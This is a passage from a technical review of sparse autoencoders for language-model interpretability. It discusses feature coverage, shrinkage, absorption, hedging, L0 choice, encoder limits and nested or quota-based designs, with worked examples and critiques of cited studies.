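With β = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, ten times as many latents cover only five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was much smaller than γ, an autoencoder with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the manifolds. On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss could keep falling past 10,000 latents, and β was roughly 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. The autoencoders had apparently learned one latent for each end of each axis, which works at any distance. Since real features usually vary in strength, Michaud and colleagues consider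 this the best argument that tiling isn't a serious problem. JumpReLU autoencoders gave similar results.

It is also unclear how quickly the frequencies of real features drop off. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope autoencoders by frequency and measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 on logarithmic axes, from which they infer that γ is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1 + γ), so these measurements give γ values of about −0.4 and −0.3. A negative γ is always smaller than β, which would put the autoencoders on the harmless side. This evidence is weak, because tiling splits a common feature into many rarer latents and could itself flatten the slope. They also estimate γ from how language models improve with size, which gives values between 0.07 and 0.34, but they call these estimates highly speculative.

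If an autoencoder tiled a manifold finely, many of its latents would point in almost the same direction. In the Gemma Scope autoencoders, only a small fraction of latents had a near-identical neighbour. Michaud and colleagues found that in one of these autoencoders, the near-identical latents were never active. An autoencoder for the image classifier Inception-v1 had a larger share of near-identical latents, but these could simply be duplicates. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders waste many latents on manifolds.

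In Dora-VAE, position could plausibly take up many latents, since every vector has a position and most of the latents that Miao and colleagues examined respond to bands of position. If position is a three-dimensional feature of varying strength, it should need only about six latents. If it follows a curve that winds through many of the 64 dimensions, it could take far more, leaving fewer of the 512 latents for everything else about a shape.

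### Coverage when the true features are known

Synthetic data can show directly which features get a latent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The features overlap, occur together and form hierarchies, and an average of 34 are active on each input. The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features can't have a latent of their own.

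Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that very rare features are hard to learn and that very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss. However, their main scores are averages over latents, so they don't measure how recovery varies with feature frequency. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which uses the same data, assumes that such autoencoders learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features and treats the other 12,288 as missing.

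The benchmark can't show whether frequency alone or frequency times squared strength determines the order. Its frequencies range from 0.4 to 0.0005, a factor of 800, while average strength falls only from 5 to 4, a factor of about 1.6 after squaring. Both rules therefore predict almost the same order. They would predict different orders if some rare features were much stronger.

Chen and colleagues' synthetic experiment with grouped latents comes closer to producing a recovery curve. Grouping the latents helped recover rare features, so coverage depends on the training method as well as the number of latents.

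*SynthSAEBench* also shows that low reconstruction error can be a poor guide to coverage. Matching Pursuit autoencoders choose active latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. Of the five types tested, they explained the most variance, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, these autoencoders explained more variance and their latents matched the features even less well. They apparently used chance overlaps to reduce the error.

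Matryoshka autoencoders, by contrast, had poor reconstruction but matched the true features best. They are trained on the summed losses of several nested autoencoders, which in this case used the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. The first 128 latents contribute to all four reconstructions, so they tend to represent common, general features.

With too few latents, an autoencoder can also lower its error by sharing a latent between features. Suppose features A and B both have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular, but only A has a latent. B is active on half of the inputs where A is active and on no others. If A's latent is tilted so that it also adds half a unit of B, the error from missing B is halved. The autoencoder then partially covers B, but its latent for A is less accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this mixing as a failure that better designs should overcome,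 since autoencoders for language models probably always have fewer latents than the model has features.

### Strong latents and influential ones

Templeton and colleagues compared how strongly latents activated with how much they affected the model's answer, using a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off each active latent in turn and measured the change in the model's likelihood of answering "Sacramento" rather than "Albany". Only three of the ten most strongly active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers, one of the five most influential, ranked 70th in activation strength, and the one for California ranked 97th.

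They call the example somewhat cherry-picked. A single prompt can't show that the autoencoder lacks latents for influential features, but this one shows that a feature's strength, which counts towards reconstruction error, can be a poor guide to its impact.

The gradient of the output with respect to the activation was a much better predictor of a latent's effect. Multiplying the gradient along a latent's direction by the latent's value estimates how switching the latent off would change the output. Eight of the ten latents with the highest estimates on this prompt were among the ten with the largest measured effects. Across the case studies, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.8.

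A training loss can use the same information. If g is the gradient and e the feature's direction, leaving the feature out changes the output by about α(g · e). The gain from a latent, measured in squared output error, becomes

$$p \times \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2\,(g \cdot e)^2 \mid \text{active}\big]$$

In the earlier example, suppose g · e is 0.1 for the common feature and 1 for the rare one. The gains are then 0.001 and 0.025, so the rare feature gets the latent. Researchers proposed two designs of this kind in 2024. End-to-end sparse autoencoders train on the change in the host's output when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Gradient sparse autoencoders use the gradient to help choose which latents stay active.

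Gradients are unreliable when the host's response is S-shaped. A feature with a presence of 1 is on a nearly flat part of the invented error curve from the previous section, so the gradient predicts that removing the feature will add 0.07 to the error, but the true increase is 0.99. A gradient-based method could therefore undervalue the features with the sharpest thresholds. End-to-end training doesn't have this problem, because it runs the host on the reconstruction and measures the full change.

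### Matched latents that never fire

A latent that points along a feature's direction may not respond to that feature. Bal tested this in the small network described earlier, which represents 22 features in 8 dimensions. For each feature, Bal found the closest decoder direction, ignoring sign, and counted the feature as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.9. Bal then presented the feature alone and checked whether the matched latent became active.

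An autoencoder with four active latents recovered all 22 features by this measure, but two of the matched latents never fired. Another with 13 active latents recovered 18 features, and three of its matched latents never fired. The five latents that never fired had similarities between 0.986 and 0.9998 to their matched features. For most of the other features in the first autoencoder, switching off the matched latent affected the intended feature far more than the rest.

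All five cases came from pairs of features that the network had stored in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8 were one such pair, and the same latent was the best match for both. A latent can be active for only one of two opposite directions, so this one responded to feature 1 and never to feature 8.

Bal concludes that the autoencoder learned one latent for the shared line, but the matching rule may have hidden a second. The rule ignores sign, so it would pass over a latent pointing almost exactly along feature 8 if the opposite latent's similarity were even 0.0001 higher. The reconstruction error suggests that something represented the missing features. Each was active on one input in twenty, with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, so omitting two of them completely would add about 0.033 to the error if their vectors had length 1. The average total error in Bal's earlier runs of the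 same configuration was only 0.011. Repeating the match with the correct sign would show whether feature 8 had its own latent.

Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure, up to 77 per cent of recovered features, based on 17 of 22 matched pairs in an earlier run. The autoencoder's recovery rate was only 11 per cent, so most of those pairs can't have met the 0.9 standard.

Bal also tested a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts. The direction for each concept was the difference between average activations on eight prompts that contained it and eight that didn't. Only seven concepts had a latent whose similarity to their direction was at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired. Switching off a matched latent typically affected words related to its own concept only about 1.6 times as much as words related to the other concepts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval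 from 0.05 to 5.3. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The autoencoder may lack separate latents for these concepts, or sixteen prompts per concept may be too few to find the right direction.

### The case for plain reconstruction

Reconstruction error is easy to measure, and lowering it usually preserves more of the information the host model uses. As Bussmann and Leask increased their GPT-2 autoencoders from 768 to 98,304 latents, reconstruction error fell by 58 per cent. They also replaced the model's original activations with the reconstructions and measured how much worse its predictions became. This damage fell from 8.5 per cent to 2.0 per cent of the damage caused by replacing the activations with zeros.

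Templeton and colleagues likewise found that autoencoders with a low training loss (reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty) tended to have interpretable latents and fewer unused ones. They call the loss a "useful proxy" but have little confidence that it is the best one. Both results are averages, so they don't rule out poor coverage of particular rare features.

Training on the output also has a weakness that plain reconstruction avoids, because very different activations can produce the same output. Heimersheim and Mendel found a plateau about 40 degrees wide in GPT-2. A reconstruction that was off by that much in a random direction would have a squared error equal to 47 per cent of the activation's squared length, but it would barely change the output loss. An autoencoder trained only on outputs could therefore learn directions that work when inserted into the host model but don't describe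 how that model represents its inputs.

Researchers may also want to find features that don't affect the current output. A feature in Sonnet for a London borough has no effect on most text, and a feature that affects only a later answer may have no effect on the next word. An output loss does little to train an autoencoder to represent such features on those inputs, but reconstruction error includes them whenever they are active.

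Neither loss solves the problem of rare features, because frequency multiplies the gain in both formulas. Adding latents can help, as can training the autoencoder on text in which the feature is more common. If the rare feature in the first example were active on one input in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, its gain in reconstruction would rise from 0.025 to 0.25, and it would get a latent before the common feature.

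## How faithfully a captured feature is represented

An autoencoder can have a latent for a feature and still represent that feature inaccurately. The latent may give the wrong strength, stay inactive on some inputs that contain the feature, or mix in parts of other features. Autoencoders usually represent strong activations more accurately than weak ones. High frequency protects against errors much less reliably than strength does, and some errors mainly affect the more frequent of two features.

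### Shrinkage

As described earlier, an L1 penalty of λ lowers the value of every active latent by λ/2 if directions don't overlap. This effect is called shrinkage, or feature suppression. Suppose λ is 0.2 and two features have presences of 2 and 0.2. Their latents have values of 1.9 and 0.1, so the strong feature loses 5 per cent of its strength and the weak one loses half. The strong feature is 10 times as strong as the weak one, but its latent's value is 19 times as large. Any feature with a presence below 0.1 has a latent value of zero.

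How often a feature occurs doesn't affect how accurately it is represented, because the penalty applies separately each time a latent is active. The autoencoder therefore reconstructs a rare, strong feature more accurately than a common, weak one.

Overlap changes the size of the loss. If two features with overlap ρ are active together, the values that minimise the loss are too low by

$$\frac{\lambda}{2(1+\rho)}$$

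With λ = 0.2, the reduction is 0.07 at an overlap of 0.5 and 0.2 at an overlap of −0.5, where the weak feature in the example disappears. Small networks often store features that share dimensions in partly opposite directions, and these features shrink most.

Gated autoencoders avoid shrinkage by not penalising latents' values, and TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders have no such penalty either. Miao and colleagues used BatchTopK for their main autoencoder, so shrinkage is an unlikely cause of their off-center transition points.

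### Absorption

Some features imply others. For example, if a token is the word "short", it also starts with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that the latent for the general feature often stays inactive when the specific feature is present, and the specific feature's latent represents both, which they call absorption.

Let e₁ be the direction of the general feature and e₂ that of the specific one, with both at right angles and both features at strength 1. The amount of absorption is a number δ between 0 and 1:

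| Latent | Encoder reads along | Decoder adds | Value when both features are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | e₁ − δe₂ | e₁ | 1 − δ |
| Specific | e₂ | e₂ + δe₁ | 1 |

When both features are present, the reconstruction is (1 − δ)e₁ + e₂ + δe₁, which equals e₁ + e₂ for any δ, so reconstruction error does not favour the correct solution. The two latents' activations sum to 2 − δ, so an L1 penalty favours full absorption, where δ = 1 and the general latent is inactive. In a TopK autoencoder, this inactivity frees a slot for another latent.

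This calculation assumes that the specific latent's direction can grow to a length of 1.41 without increasing the sparsity penalty. If directions must have length 1, the latent's value has to rise to 1.41 instead, but the penalty is still lower than for two latents with values of 1.

Chanin and colleagues tested an autoencoder with four latents on four features at right angles to one another. One of these, the general feature, was active on 25 per cent of inputs, and another, the specific feature, on 5 per cent. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the specific feature appeared only alongside the general one, the general feature's latent did not respond to inputs that contained both, so it missed a fifth of the general feature's occurrences. The latents for the other two features remained correct.

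Absorption was only partial when the general feature varied in strength:

| General feature | Specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These values fit the formula with δ = 0.78 and directions of length 1. The general latent outputs only the part of the feature's strength above 0.78, so a 10 per cent fall in strength cuts its output by almost half. Partial absorption also occurred when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5 per cent of the time. The general latent then had a value of 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present.

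The same thing happens in language models. One of the Gemma Scope autoencoders, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent that is active on most tokens starting with S. On "short", this latent is inactive and a latent for that word is active instead. The direction of the "short" latent has a similarity of 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. However, the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the feature.

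Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S when it had to name the word's first letter. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, so the model was using the absorbed component to answer.

Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider autoencoders and in those with a lower L0. The measured rate is probably too low, because a case counts only if the main latent is completely inactive and a single other latent accounts for most of the effect.

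The general feature develops gaps even though it is more frequent than the specific one. A specific feature can absorb a general one only if the specific feature has its own latent, and common features are more likely to have their own latents. The gaps therefore probably fall on fairly common examples of the general feature, which makes them more serious than gaps on obscure examples.

Absorption also distorts measurements of a feature's impact. Removing the "short" latent also removes part of the "starts with S" feature, so "short" seems to have more impact than it does. The "starts with S" latent is inactive on the same input, so removing it has no effect, however much the model relies on that feature.

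### Hedging

Absorption occurs when both features have latents. If only one has a latent, that latent may include part of the other feature, as described in the previous section. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging.

They trained autoencoders with a single latent on two features at right angles. Feature A was active on a quarter of inputs, and they varied how often feature B accompanied it:

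| B active when A is present | B active when A is absent | What A's latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | A alone |
| 20% | 0% | A plus some of B |
| 20% | 10% | A plus some of B with a weak L1 penalty, A alone with a strong one |
| 10% | 20% | A minus some of B |

In the first case, the decoder's constant offset learned B with a strength of 0.2, which is B's average presence. In the second, the latent's similarity to B was about a quarter of its similarity to A. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because B never appears without A, so including B in the latent doesn't make the latent active more often.

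The quarter follows from minimising squared error. In the second case, A is alone on 20 per cent of inputs and accompanied by B on 5 per cent. A latent that points exactly along A misses B completely, which gives an average error of 0.050. If the constant offset is zero, the best direction contains 0.24 times as much B as A and lowers the error to 0.038. But whenever A is alone, the reconstruction then includes B at 0.22, although B is absent from the input.

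The learned direction for A mixes in more of B when B is stronger. If B had a strength of 2 in the same example, the best direction would contain 0.78 times as much of B as of A. Mixing decreases when A occurs alone more often, because each additional input with A alone increases the error of a direction tilted toward B.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and training it further. They also trained the original autoencoder further on the same text. If the older latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents learned, their directions should have moved along the new latents' directions. They measured this movement and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions.

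In autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging occurred at every size tested but was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below. In one example, a single added latent learned to respond to code that loads style sheets into a web page. The older latent that lost most of this component responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to style sheets and other kinds of file.

The measure may exaggerate hedging. Trained latents tend to point in directions where activations vary most, and ordinary changes during further training probably do too, so random directions would be too low a baseline. Comparing the new latents with directions from an unrelated autoencoder for the same layer would be a better control.

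A wider autoencoder has less hedging but more absorption, so no width eliminates both errors.

### Too few active slots

Even with a latent for every feature, an autoencoder can learn wrong directions if it can activate too few latents per input. Suppose features A and B are at right angles and both have strength 1. Each appears alone on 10 per cent of inputs, and they appear together on another 10 per cent. The autoencoder has a latent for each feature but can activate only one per input.

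With one active slot and the correct directions, the autoencoder misses one feature whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.10. It can lower the error to 0.038 by leaving A's latent unchanged and tilting B's until it contains 0.62 times as much of A as of B. The tilted latent reconstructs most of the sum when both features are present, but when B is alone, the reconstruction includes 0.45 of A even though A is absent from the input. With two active slots, the correct directions would give no error.

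Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same incentive in a synthetic test with 50 features, of which an average of 11 were active, in 100 dimensions. At an L0 of 5, a trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions had an error of 4.88. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained autoencoders explained more than twice as much variance as those with the correct directions, although their latents barely resembled the features. Ranking autoencoder designs by their reconstruction at a given L0, as is common, can therefore favour less accurate latents.

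At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in other features, and the latents for frequent features were the worst affected. This is further evidence that frequency doesn't simply protect a feature. A frequent feature is active alongside many others, so its latent has more opportunities to reduce the error by mixing them in. An L0 of 18, which was too high, also led to mixing, but many latents remained correct.

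Latents also mix features that rarely appear together, but with a negative sign. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component for Harry Potter, so it would respond less to French poetry in the rare passage that also mentions Harry Potter.

To find a suitable L0 without knowing the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how far ordinary activations extend along the decoder directions of latents that should be inactive. If those directions don't mix features, the extent should be close to zero. In the synthetic test, it was lowest at the correct L0 of 11. In autoencoders with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. In a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, small groups of latents were also most useful for classifying text at an L0 of about 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so their directions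 may mix features heavily.

However, there may not be a single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents for Gemma seemed to become cleaner while others seemed to become more mixed.

Miao and colleagues' main autoencoder had eight active slots per vector, and doubling that number nearly halved its relative error. Extra slots usually reduce the error anyway, so this doesn't prove that eight was too few. But if eight was too few, some of the directions Miao and colleagues removed may have contained parts of companion features.

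### What a one-step encoder cannot separate

An ordinary encoder computes each latent from a single weighted sum of the layer's activations. When the layer represents many features, that sum can't remove the interference from every other feature that might be active at the same time.

An example from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, shows the problem with three features whose directions are at 120 degrees in a plane. Their presences are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. If the encoder reads along each feature's own direction, every other feature subtracts half its presence:

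| Feature | True presence | Calculation | Value after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.35 − 0.15 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.35 − 0.25 = −0.3 | 0 |

The strongest feature loses more than half its value and the other two drop to zero. The encoder causes only part of this error. Three directions at 120 degrees to each other cancel out when their presences are equal, so presences of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce the same activation as 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The host model has already lost the difference between these two cases, so no encoder could recover it.

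A better encoder could still find 0.4 and 0.2. To remove the interference, it would have to read feature 1 with one weighted sum when feature 2 is its companion and a different one when feature 3 is. A latent in an ordinary autoencoder has only one weighted sum. O'Neill and colleagues' proof, mentioned earlier, shows that this limitation applies to such encoders more generally.

An encoder that works in several steps can adapt to the features present. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) applies matching pursuit, the step-by-step method from the previous section, to sparse autoencoders. In the example above, the first step finds 0.3 of feature 1, and the second finds 0.15 of feature 2, which the one-step encoder missed. Further steps bring the estimates closer to the true values of 0.4 and 0.2.

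More accurate encoding doesn't guarantee more accurate features, though, as the poor match between these autoencoders' latents and the true features in *SynthSAEBench* showed.

A feature's capacity in the host can matter more than its strength. In another example from Cui and colleagues, a feature with a presence of 0.5 has a dimension to itself, while two with presences of 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions along another. The autoencoder gives them values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 respectively, so the weakest feature appears to be the strongest. If training gives more capacity to features with a high loss weight, as it does in toy models, those features should be easier for an autoencoder to read accurately. This benefit would be indirect, because the autoencoder's own loss contains no information about those weights.

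### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders discourage absorption because their inner levels have to reconstruct the activation without the later latents. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" belongs to an inner level and the one for "short" belongs only to the outer level. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short", the inner reconstruction can't include the general feature.

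In the two-feature calculation, the inner reconstruction misses a fraction δ of the general feature, which adds δ² to its squared error. If both levels have an L1 penalty of λ (less than 1), total loss is lowest at δ = λ instead of δ = 1. With λ = 0.1, absorption falls from 100 to 10 per cent.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary sparse autoencoder with a Matryoshka one in a synthetic test with a tree of general and specific features. The ordinary autoencoder's general latents turned off when a more specific feature was present, while the Matryoshka autoencoder's stayed active.

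They also observed absorption in ordinary autoencoders for a small language model trained on children's stories. An autoencoder with 300 latents had one that responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily", which had its own latent.

On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka autoencoders had much less absorption than ordinary ones at an L0 of 40 and performed better at classifying text and removing chosen concepts. They reconstructed activations slightly less accurately and took somewhat longer to train. Google uses nested dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, its second public collection of autoencoders.

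The inner levels are effectively narrow autoencoders, so their latents are prone to hedging. General features lose fewer activations to specific ones, but their latents may include parts of features that only the outer levels represent.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues try to balance hedging against absorption by giving the inner levels less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to a general feature's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel out. In a synthetic test with one general feature and three specific ones, an inner weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents.

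They then trained autoencoders with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, on Gemma 2 2B. Autoencoders that gave each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger level did better on several tests than those with equal weights or an ordinary autoencoder. On one test of concept removal, higher weights on the smaller levels worked better, which they couldn't explain. They also show that a single weight can't always balance the errors for every feature, because features differ in how often they occur together.

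*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training also doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Sharing out the active slots

TopK gives every token the same number of active slots, even though some tokens are harder to reconstruct than others. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) pools the slots for a whole batch of tokens and proposes two ways to divide them.

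Mutual Choice closely resembles BatchTopK and keeps the largest values in the batch. Suppose one feature has a presence of 2 on ten tokens, another has a presence of 0.5 on ten others, and only ten values can be kept. All ten will come from the strong feature. This minimizes reconstruction error, but the host model may depend more on the weak feature. Ayonrinde acknowledges that small activations can be critically important and that current autoencoders struggle to capture them.

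Feature Choice instead gives each latent a quota of tokens per batch, and the latent is active on the tokens where its reading is highest. This protects weak features, because a latent competes only with its own readings on other tokens. Equal quotas work badly, since features differ widely in frequency. Ayonrinde therefore sets the quotas by a Zipf distribution, which also describes word frequencies. The latent with rank i gets a quota proportional to

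$$\frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

For GPT-2 Small, α was about 1 and β about 6.8, so the latent ranked 100th gets roughly nine times the quota of the one ranked 1,000th. The Zipf quotas preserved more of the model's ability to predict text than equal quotas did, scoring over 10 percentage points higher on a scale where 100 means no loss. Feature Choice also outperformed TopK at the same sparsity.

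Ayonrinde reports that Feature Choice leaves no latents permanently inactive, even in very wide autoencoders. The quota guarantees this by making every latent active in every batch, so the result doesn't show that all the latents are useful.

Quotas can also make rare latents less accurate. The experiments used batches of 1,536 tokens. A feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens is absent from about 98 per cent of these batches, but its latent must still activate on at least one token in each, so most of its activations would be false. Larger batches would help, and so would treating the quotas as upper limits, like the targets that Chen and colleagues set for their groups of latents.

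### Reweighting the reconstruction error

An autoencoder can reconstruct an activation perfectly while getting the presences of its features wrong. In the example with presences of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the latents' values were 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The two opposite features contribute 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 to the activation, and a single latent with a value of 0.2 reproduces this exactly, so the reconstruction error is zero. The squared error in the presences, however, is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28.

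Cui and colleagues describe this gap in general terms. Let r be the list of errors in the presences and W the matrix whose columns are the features' directions. If the encoder reads along those directions, the two errors are

$$\text{reconstruction error} = \|W r\|^2, \qquad \text{error in the presences} = \|r\|^2$$

The two expressions are equal for features at right angles, but the errors of overlapping features can cancel out in the first. Cui and colleagues prove that an autoencoder of the kind they analyse can recover all the features when they are extremely sparse, meaning that two are almost never active together. They argue that recovery generally fails when features are less sparse.

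The theory applies more narrowly than this suggests. The proof of recovery assumes that no two features overlap positively, but at most 2d directions can meet that condition in d dimensions. Cui and colleagues' synthetic test has 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40. Many pairs must therefore have overlapped positively, unless the network that produced the activations had dropped most of the features.

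The analysis also leaves out the sparsity penalty. Without that penalty, an autoencoder with 40 latents could reconstruct every activation in 20 dimensions exactly by using two opposite latents for each axis, even if it found none of the true features. With that many latents, reconstruction error alone can't identify the right solution. In the synthetic test, latents did respond to fewer features as the features became sparser, which agrees with the theory's main prediction.

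To reduce the gap, Cui and colleagues multiply the reconstruction error in each dimension of the activation by a weight γ_i before squaring it. Dimensions that fewer features share get higher weights. The true features are unknown in practice, so Cui and colleagues estimate how many features share a dimension from how much its values vary, assuming that dimensions shared by fewer features vary more.

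In the synthetic test, the weighted loss lowered the error in the feature presences when features were not very sparse, with little change in reconstruction error. The test on Pythia-160M compared weighted and ordinary autoencoders with 32 active latents on each of the 12 layers. A language model described each latent from the inputs that activated it most, and another used the description to predict whether the latent would be active on further inputs. These predictions were on average 3.8 percentage points more accurate for the weighted autoencoders, with gains of 0.8 to 6.9 points across the layers.

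This shows that the latents became easier to describe, not that they matched the host's features more closely. Weighting also can't recover presences that the host has lost. In the example with two opposite features, the reconstruction error is already zero, so it stays zero under any weighting.

Another limitation is that the method works best when some individual dimensions hold few features, whereas features in most networks don't line up with single neurons. Cui and colleagues tested it on images using a network trained in a way that produces some such dimensions, because they thought the dimensions of ordinary image networks mixed too many features.

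The weights also favour features that already have the most capacity in the host model. Errors in crowded dimensions count for less, so features there could be represented less accurately even as the average score rises. Reporting the error separately for high- and low-capacity features, which the synthetic test allows, would show whether this happens.
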